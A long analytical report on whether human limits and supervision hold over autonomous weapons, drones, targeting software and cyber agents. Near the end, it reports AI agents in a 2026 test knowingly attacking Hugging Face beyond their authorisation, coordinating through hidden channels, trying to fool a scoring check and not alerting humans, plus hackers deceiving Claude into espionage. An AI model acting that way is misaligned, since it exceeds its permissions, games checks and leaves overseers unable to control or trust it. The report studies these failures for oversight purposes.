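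### Why jamming favours autonomy in Ukraine

Armies in Ukraine accept these risks largely because their radio links keep failing. So far they have mostly used machine vision for the last stretch of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The operator then has to predict only a short time ahead. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link 2,000 metres from its target arrives 72 seconds later.

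Ukraine has been lengthening that distance. UNN's *Covering up to 25 km and hitting targets* describes a training-ground trial by the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme. Strike drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometres and hit targets under several types of jamming. Some completed every task, and Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, promised to expand production quickly. On a real mission of that length at the same speed, a drone jammed from the start would fly for 15 minutes without updates from its operator. That may matter little if the target is a bridge, but a lorry could be several kilometres away by then.

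The next step is to let the software find the target when the weapon gets there. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of August 2026, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

Armies can avoid jamming without taking that step. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so a pilot can watch and steer until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits range and snags on trees.

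### Libya, Spiderweb and the V2U

The Libyan case is the oldest of the five main combat cases, and the evidence for it is limited. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Kargu-2 drones and other weapons had pursued supply convoys and retreating fighters during the country's civil war. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) quotes the panel as describing "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability" that needed no data link between operator and weapon. But the panel listed remotely piloted aircraft alongside autonomous weapons in its account of the pursuit, so it is unclear which of them hit anything. Newshub also says it is unclear whether the autonomous drones killed anyone.

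A missing data link does not prove that software chose the targets in Libya, and the manufacturer, STM, disputes that it did. The Bumblebee at Borysivka also had no link when it struck, but two people had picked the building. Nobody has publicly established who chose the targets in Libya or what limits anyone set on area or time, so the case offers almost no evidence about whether such limits hold.

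People's role is clearer in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. If a quadcopter then lost its signal, its software could correct its course, identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. People therefore chose the airfield and the group of aircraft, and software may have chosen among the aircraft. It is unclear how many drones, if any, finished the attack under software control.

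An airfield is about as predictable as a target can be. Bombers have a distinctive shape, stand in the open, take time to move and are seldom near civilian vehicles. Software that targets lorries on a public road is unlikely to be as reliable.

Accounts of Russia's V2U drone differ on whether anyone can control it in flight. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, goes further than Ukrainian intelligence, reporting that the drone has no communication channels and has attacked groups of people, including at markets. But Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the V2U has a two-way link over LTE, the mobile-phone standard. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that on some flights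 a person picked the objective and the software guided only the last stretch.

These accounts could all be true of different flights. A drone with an LTE modem might be under a pilot's control near a phone mast and on its own a few kilometres farther on. The reported market attacks are therefore hard to interpret. Software may have selected the crowd by mistake or attacked a target that matched its profile, or a pilot may have watched the video and chosen the market. An AI-generated summary is not enough to establish which happened, and the limits the Russians set are not publicly known.

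### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut. Some reports name the test after Bakhmut, the larger town. By his account, people chose an area and the ten drones made all the other decisions. Tom's Hardware quotes him as telling New Scientist, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

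That prediction is confident but undemanding, because the software cannot pick a wrong target if the commander treats everything in the area as one. The legal judgment then depends entirely on whether the area held no civilians and no soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. A piloted drone could have checked for civilians just before the launch, but surrender is harder to rule out because a soldier may surrender only when he sees the attacking drone.

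The reported result also leaves about seven of the ten drones unaccounted for, even if the two soldiers and the truck were each hit by a separate one. The others may have missed, hit the same truck, or come down outside the area, and no video from them can show which happened. Small Wars Journal says more generally that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

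Accounts differ on how far to trust the story. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a German report, presents it as a weapons producer's claim. Tom's Hardware called the interview the most compelling evidence yet of killing at an AI's sole discretion, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as established. ntv's caution seems right, because Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living and Ukraine officially fields no weapon that can select and engage targets without a person.

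### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had chosen that station and that software trained to recognise propane tanks was to pick the exact target.

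The drone did not reach the tanks. DroneXL reports that it failed to get round an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Ukrainian investigators thought the drone flew without a pilot because it was in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones also had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and they contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

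None of this proves that software chose the target. As DroneXL points out, a drone without an antenna might be flying to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. Such a drone could still use a Jetson, although DroneXL says it would have no need for one. The V2U uses the same module to compare the ground below with stored pictures, which helps it keep to its route when satellite navigation fails. After Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found a Jetson in a Russian cruise missile, its *War&Sanctions* (2026) stated only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

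The strongest evidence is the module's code, which was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could read which types of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but that does not confirm what the code did. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in The New York Times's article, according to Meduza. The evidence of autonomy is good, but most of it comes from officials on one side of the war.

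Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". That phrase obscures which decisions people made. If operators picked the station and software picked a tank within it, an American official could argue that the tanks were a "specific target group" and that the drone was therefore semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

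On the Ukrainian account, the people died because the drone hit a building on the way, not because the software mistook them for propane tanks. A limit on target type restricts what a drone aims at but does not protect people under the flight path if the drone crashes.

The operators had reportedly chosen one petrol station in a city, and anyone who sends explosives towards propane tanks beside an apartment building can foresee that people may die. The operators were therefore less remote from these deaths than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests by asking who intended them, given that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim". A petrol station is also normally a civilian object, so the attack might have been unlawful even if the drone had flown perfectly.

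Russia was already attacking petrol stations on a large scale. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* reports that Russian forces destroyed more than 150 of them in three months with the larger Geran-2 drones. In Zaporizhzhia alone, the acting mayor counted 54 drone strikes on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July. People had chosen petrol stations as a type of target, whether or not software made the final choice in each strike.

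Russia had been testing the AI-guided Molniya in Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Ukraine. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them. If he is right, the people who launched the drone did not yet have an error rate on which to base a prediction.

### Which records would show that a limit held

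These cases show how each kind of limit can fail, but they don't provide an error rate. Nobody has said publicly how many of the 54 strikes in Zaporizhzhia involved software that chose its own target, and flights that harm no one seldom make the news.

An area limit protects people only if an explosion would be acceptable anywhere inside the area and along the weapon's route. That may have been true on the depopulated front near Bakhmut. In Zaporizhzhia, a tight boundary around the petrol station would not have protected the people beside the apartment building.

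Limiting software to certain types of target can make it more predictable, but those types may still include things it should not attack. Software might recognise propane tanks in a city as easily as aircraft on a military airfield. Time limits are the hardest to assess because it is not publicly known whether any of these drones had one other than battery life.

To check whether a limit held, investigators would need to know what the commander approved and what the weapon then did.

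| Limit | What the army should save before launch | What would show that the limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The boundary and the planned route | A log of positions, compared with where the drone fell |
| Time | The moment when the search must end | The time of each strike, from the drone or from another drone's video |
| Target type | The profile, the software version and the minimum score for a match | The pictures that the software matched, with their scores |
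| No civilians nearby | The latest survey of the area and when someone made it | Pictures of the area just before and after the strike |

The Zaporizhzhia module gave investigators part of the middle column, the terrain images and the types of object. Those files show what the Russians programmed the drone to look for, but not what its camera saw on 6 July. An army would normally encrypt such a module to keep the enemy from reading it, and investigators would then need the army's help to decrypt it.

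Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when an enemy jams a drone, it becomes "impossible to verify" what the drone saw or targeted. That is often true of a drone that explodes, because the blast destroys its memory. But armies can still get a record if the drone transmits a few pictures whenever its link returns, or if a second drone films the strike from a distance and carries the recording home. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so their memories might have survived.

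An army could use such records to check its predictions. The commander who expects 0.4 wrong matches per mission should see about eight in 20 missions. If the logs contain 25, the error rate in the places where she uses the drones is about three times the 1% measured in the trials, and she should ground them or shrink the search area until someone finds out why.

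## Whether a human supervisor can stop a wrong attack in time

Suppose the limits set at activation have failed, and a drone's software has matched a milk tanker to its profile of a rocket launcher. An operator who is watching can still veto the strike. Supervised weapons depend on that veto, and so do armies that let software draw up lists of targets for an officer to approve. A veto needs five things:

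- a signal that something may be wrong, which a score of 95% for the tanker doesn't provide
- information from outside the software, because a picture that misled the machine may mislead the operator too
- enough time to compare the two
- a way of stopping the attack that still works, such as a radio link that nobody has jammed
- freedom to use it, which an operator lacks if her superiors punish her for every launcher she lets go

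### Twenty alerts in ten minutes

Time is the easiest of the five to measure. In a hypothetical case, one operator receives 20 alerts in ten minutes and must approve or reject a strike for each. A proper check takes 45 seconds, so she can finish only 13 in the time available (600 ÷ 45 = 13.3) and must decide on the other seven without checking them.

If two of the 20 alerts are wrong and she picks the ones to check at random, the chance that she checks both wrong ones is 13/20 × 12/19, or about 41%. That leaves a 59% chance that at least one is among the seven she doesn't check. Approving all seven would cause 0.7 wrong strikes every ten minutes on average, and rejecting them all would mean giving up an average of 6.3 real targets.

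Which of these is worse depends on the mission. On a ship under missile attack, rejecting seven real alerts could kill the whole crew. In a hunt for rocket launchers, it lets some launchers survive until the next search. An army can settle the matter in advance by deciding what happens when nobody answers an alert. For most attacks, the safer rule is to let the alert expire without attacking.

A second operator raises the number of checks to 26, enough for all 20 alerts if they are spread out. If they all arrive together and the targets will be gone in five minutes, two operators can check only 12. This calculation also assumes that a check always catches a mistake.

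### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has relied on human operators to prevent wrong attacks for decades. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. A battery's radar display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query, which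 a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The inquiry found several causes. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover designs from around the world, though Iraq posed a much narrower threat. A descending Tornado met those criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery's equipment could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists this isolation as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone; the crew launched the missile.

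The crew had a minute and could have held fire, but they lacked independent information. The missing reply seemed to confirm what the display showed, but the computer had already used it to classify the aircraft as a missile, so the crew were counting one piece of evidence twice. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They had been trained to fire early and trust the system. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

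Commanders then tried to add a second check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could track a target in automatic mode but not shoot until somebody made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this failed. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot.

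Central Command differs on one point, saying in its summary that the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that headquarters repeated the mistake, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If Hawley is right, the extra step failed because the person in charge of it didn't know, or forgot under pressure, that making a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had shot at an aircraft. If Hawley is right, the director was close to being a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system that others designed and set up.

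### Why a rare error mattered so much

The automation did what it was designed to do. Patriot batteries fired interceptors at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The two mistaken shootings amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American batteries because real targets were so scarce.

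The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust it, was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. The board also found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. It wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

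The crews were poorly prepared for that role. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that their officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that their skill at tracking everything else in the sky had "atrophied". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's board criticised training built on "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this.

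Boredom made things worse. The general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen on which nothing happens, and they have little reason to get better at it when the machine is nearly always right.

### The airliner over the Gulf

An American crew made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system had accurate data on the airliner, which was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them at high speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The captain ordered two missiles fired when the plane was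 nine miles away, and all 290 people aboard died. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators thought the crew had been under severe stress.

The Aegis system contributed to the confusion aboard USS Vincennes, even though the case is the standard example of people overruling a machine that was right. Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474. It then matched the plane to a track from another ship, USS Sides, adopted that ship's number for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that this was true of the Navy jet. Every measurement was correct, but the captain was misled because nobody noticed that the track number had been reassigned.

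The captain of Sides, which was nearby, had worked out from his own radar that the contact was an airliner. Telling Vincennes might have saved the plane, but he assumed that its better radar showed the same thing, so he didn't pass the information on.

Telling crews in general to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado but could not have saved Flight 655. Crews need to know which of a system's outputs are reliable and be able to check them quickly. Better displays can help, for instance by warning everyone who has used a track number in the past few minutes that it now belongs to another aircraft.

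### An order to stop that took five minutes

The US Navy had many of the same problems on 21 December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning American F/A-18s for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at them in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet ejected just before a missile reached it. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos*, citing the Navy's investigation, that the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

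Somebody in the carrier group quickly noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile was, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then it was too late to help the first two jets, but the ship had also targeted a third, which it did not fire on.

Equipment faults had undermined the crew's judgment long before the launch. The data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and the friend-or-foe system had been unreliable for weeks. People on the Gettysburg believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had also spent nearly 60% of its time at sea apart from the carrier it was protecting. The crew had the authority and the means to stop the attack but didn't know in time that they needed to.

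### What people do with a machine's advice

Accidents show how supervision fails but not how often, because nobody records when an operator rejects a bad recommendation. Experiments can count both the failures and the rejections. The largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), involved 9,000 adults in nine countries.

In one experiment, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Trust in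 AI seems to rise with a little familiarity, then fall as familiarity grows.

The differences are modest, though, and switching was not always a mistake, since much of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a graver decision, whether to fire a missile. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall which it was. A robot gave its opinion before they chose whether to fire. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong,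 and it disagreed with them at random in half the rounds.

| | Laboratory experiment at a university | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Rounds in which people changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Rounds in which they reversed the decision on firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

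In the online experiment, people's initial judgments were well above chance, but their final judgments were below chance when the robot disagreed. Those who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with. Reconsidering when unsure is sensible, but the robot's advice contained no useful information. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was useless. An officer who approves strikes and seldom hears who was in the building has similarly little chance to discover that a system's advice is bad.

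None of these people were soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military procedures. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report the closest test of a military group in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

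The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for tested and untested advisers.

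Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is doubtful. Judging by the number of rounds analysed, it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's initial answer, where keeping a right answer would have been counted as rejecting advice. The comparison on wrong advice is more reliable. The cadets' initial answers were more often right, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them, yet they followed it less often.

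Automation bias probably depends more on what people are taught about a system than on whether they are soldiers. The cadets had studied the limits of AI, whereas the fully trained Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been taught to trust the system. The comparison with civilians doesn't show that soldiers in general resist automation bias, because the cadets were volunteers in an introductory course and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

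People may also be more sceptical of some kinds of advice than others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often questioned whether a robot understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But this finding relies on participants' own explanations of their choices. A person can also distrust a computer's moral advice and still accept its identification of an aircraft.

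### Lavender and the reported 20 seconds

The best-known claim about rushed approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted six Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, software that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. By their account, officers sometimes approved a strike after about 20 seconds, mainly spent confirming that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

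The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. In a footnote that relies on later Washington Post reporting, they call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. No public log of approvals settles the dispute, so the reported review time remains a specific allegation by anonymous officers.

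The two explanations can both be true. Suppose a commander accepts a list on which one name in ten is wrong, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each name. In an hour, the reviewer can check 180 names, about 18 of them wrong. Checking only that each target is a man would remove any women listed by mistake but leave in every man the software has mistaken for a fighter. Spending ten minutes on each name would not help much if the reviewer only looked at the same data for longer. The number of wrong names that get through therefore depends on both the error rate the commander accepts and the reviewer's access to other intelligence.

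### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States relied more openly on AI in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to recommend and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

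A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each target, because many teams can work at once and planners had probably studied some targets long before the war. Cooper's "seconds" may also refer to how fast the software gathers information, which would leave more time for judgment. Some of the gains in speed clearly protected people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that threat warnings that once took 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two or three seconds.

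There are still reasons to worry about the review. Kahn and colleagues note that before the war, a US Army corps had used Maven to do with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those 2,000 people could have noticed a mistake. If Davidovic is right that software that combines intelligence makes the important choices before anyone sees a recommendation, the remaining 20 may also have little to check the recommendation against.

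Former officials told Newsweek that the systems had mostly worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). One of them, Steven Feldstein, said armed forces were using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not amount to control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

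A deadly strike on a school in Minab brought the issue to wider attention. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer gives an outsider's opinion that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. No official finding appears to be public on whether software recommended the school, what the reviewers saw or how long they took.

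The Pentagon does not seem to have published review times or an error rate for the whole campaign either. Even a 1% error rate would mean about 130 wrong targets among 13,000, but nobody outside the military can say whether the true rate was higher or lower. The public evidence from Iran therefore shows how fast the strikes were carried out, but very little about how well people reviewed them before approval.

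### What makes supervision better

After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing, put incidents like the two shootings into its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before they became expert. Similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. Hawley thinks crews need practice on hard and misleading cases to learn when to trust the system. The West Point results are consistent with this, but they can't show that the cadets' training caused the difference.

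Hawley warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992 and felt ignored, so he is not a neutral witness. But he doesn't oppose automation, and he accepts that in a mass missile attack, operators who insist on approving every shot could lose the battle.

Design can help by making people think before they see the machine's answer, or by showing the answer only when they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest both, citing an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust. That experiment involved planning healthy meals, so its results may not carry over to combat. In Holbrook and colleagues' own study, participants had also chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. A second source of evidence, such as a different sensor, is likely to help the operator more than a pause. Long explanations from the software are a doubtful remedy, because research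 reviewed by Kahn and colleagues suggests that they can increase misplaced trust. The same review suggests that people misplace their trust more often when a system has been consistently accurate.

Some of the best fixes are outside the operator's control. After the Tornado was lost, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off. Either measure might have alerted the pilots to the fault long before the Patriot crew had to make a decision.

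Slower procedures have a mixed record. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The standby rule introduced afterwards failed within two weeks because it depended on everyone remembering which mode the battery was in. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they also launched nothing, and by luck no more missiles came. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission.

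An army attacking fixed targets has no such excuse. An extra hour of independent review by one analyst for each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would have taken 13,000 hours. Over 38 days, that would have required about 15 analysts on duty at any time, or perhaps 60 in total to allow for shifts and rest. The first day would have required about 42 at once, unless planners had done some of the reviews before the war. Even this many analysts with the right training and access to separate intelligence would be hard to find, and some targets would move before the hour was up. But an attack on a bridge or a missile factory can wait an hour, so an army that rushes the approval has chosen not to assign enough analysts.

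## Whether AI agents keep to their orders in cyber operations

Software sent into an enemy network can be impossible to recall, like the drone at Borysivka after it lost its signal. To judge whether the software kept to its orders, an investigator has to know what people authorised, what the software decided by itself, what people could still stop, and where the damage occurred. Governments rarely disclose what they authorised, so the best-documented cases are two old worms, a spying campaign that an AI company uncovered, and some tests that went wrong.

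### Two worms that ran as written

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz before researchers discovered it in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, though neither has acknowledged it. Its programmers allowed it to do damage only where it found an arrangement of industrial equipment that matched the plant's. On other computers it did little but copy itself. By the end of September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 40% of them outside Iran, but nobody has reported physical damage at any other plant.

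The limit on damage therefore held, although Stuxnet spread far beyond its target. The owners of a German factory who found the worm on their computers still had to remove it, and they could not know at first that it would not damage their machinery.

David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that after the Stuxnet worm escaped, President Obama asked whether to end the operation and decided to continue it. He could stop the release of new versions, but nobody could recall the copies already spreading. The programmers had set those copies to stop spreading in June 2012. An expiry date is a crude limit, but it works without a link to an operator, so it is useful for any tool that enters an isolated network.

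NotPetya had no comparable check on what it damaged. According to a later US indictment, Russian military intelligence officers released it in June 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It made data unrecoverable on the machines it reached and spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of companies with offices there. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, reported an attack.

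Outsiders don't know what limits, if any, the Russian officers behind NotPetya had been given. The officers may have foreseen the damage abroad and accepted it, or they may have meant to hurt only Ukraine and misjudged how far company networks reach. In either case, the worm ran as programmed. Its developers could have narrowed its effects only by writing limits into the code beforehand, as Stuxnet's developers did.

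### Spies who left most of the work to Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude as an AI agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to take.

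The percentage is a poor measure of control. If people make five decisions and software makes 5,000, the five may still matter most, as long as the people know what they are approving. That was doubtful here, because Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Such errors waste time in spying, but an officer who approves an attack based on an invented finding may hit the wrong network.

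The hackers also deceived Claude by telling it that it worked for a security company and was testing a client's defences. Its actions broke Anthropic's rules but mostly served the hackers' purposes. An army would have to worry about the same kind of deception, because an agent that follows orders faithfully can still take them from the wrong person.

Some security specialists doubted the account. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other companies would have needed to check it, and it soon had to correct a statement about how fast the attack ran. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get such good results from models that frustrated everyone else. Anthropic, which sells AI, also used the episode to argue that defenders need it. The basic claim is credible, because the company could see what the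 hackers' accounts had asked Claude to do. The 80 to 90% figure is much less certain, because it depends on how Anthropic chose to count work.

### Seven hundred agents attack a bystander

No government appears to have published an account of how an AI agent behaved in an offensive military operation in 2026. The US Army said in October that no agent had strayed yet, but it was referring to agents on its own network. The most detailed evidence comes from a civilian test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to attack the company.

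OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was supposed to work alone, break into one practice program through one specified flaw, and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. They were warned in their instructions that any other method would fail. But the designers of the exercise estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified flaw, so many agents had no permitted way to succeed.

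About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on OpenAI's internal systems and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the exercise's hidden strings without breaking into anything, and could have handed in their answers on the first night. But they had read a paper about the exercise and expected a second check, which OpenAI wasn't running, on how they had obtained the strings. They spent days looking for ways to fool that check, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

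The agents understood that they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, though the agent that vetoed it was probably attacking Hugging Face too. These objections seldom changed what the agents did. A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

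Other agents also began to give orders. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. Tomašev and colleagues had warned that a small misreading can pass down a long chain of delegation. Here the chain started with an agent that had no authority to give orders. The agents also couldn't be sure who was giving the orders. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An enemy who found such a channel in a military network might be able to issue commands through it.

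The agents had a way of checking one another's plans, but a person could not have used it. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

### How the attack ended, and what it can tell an army

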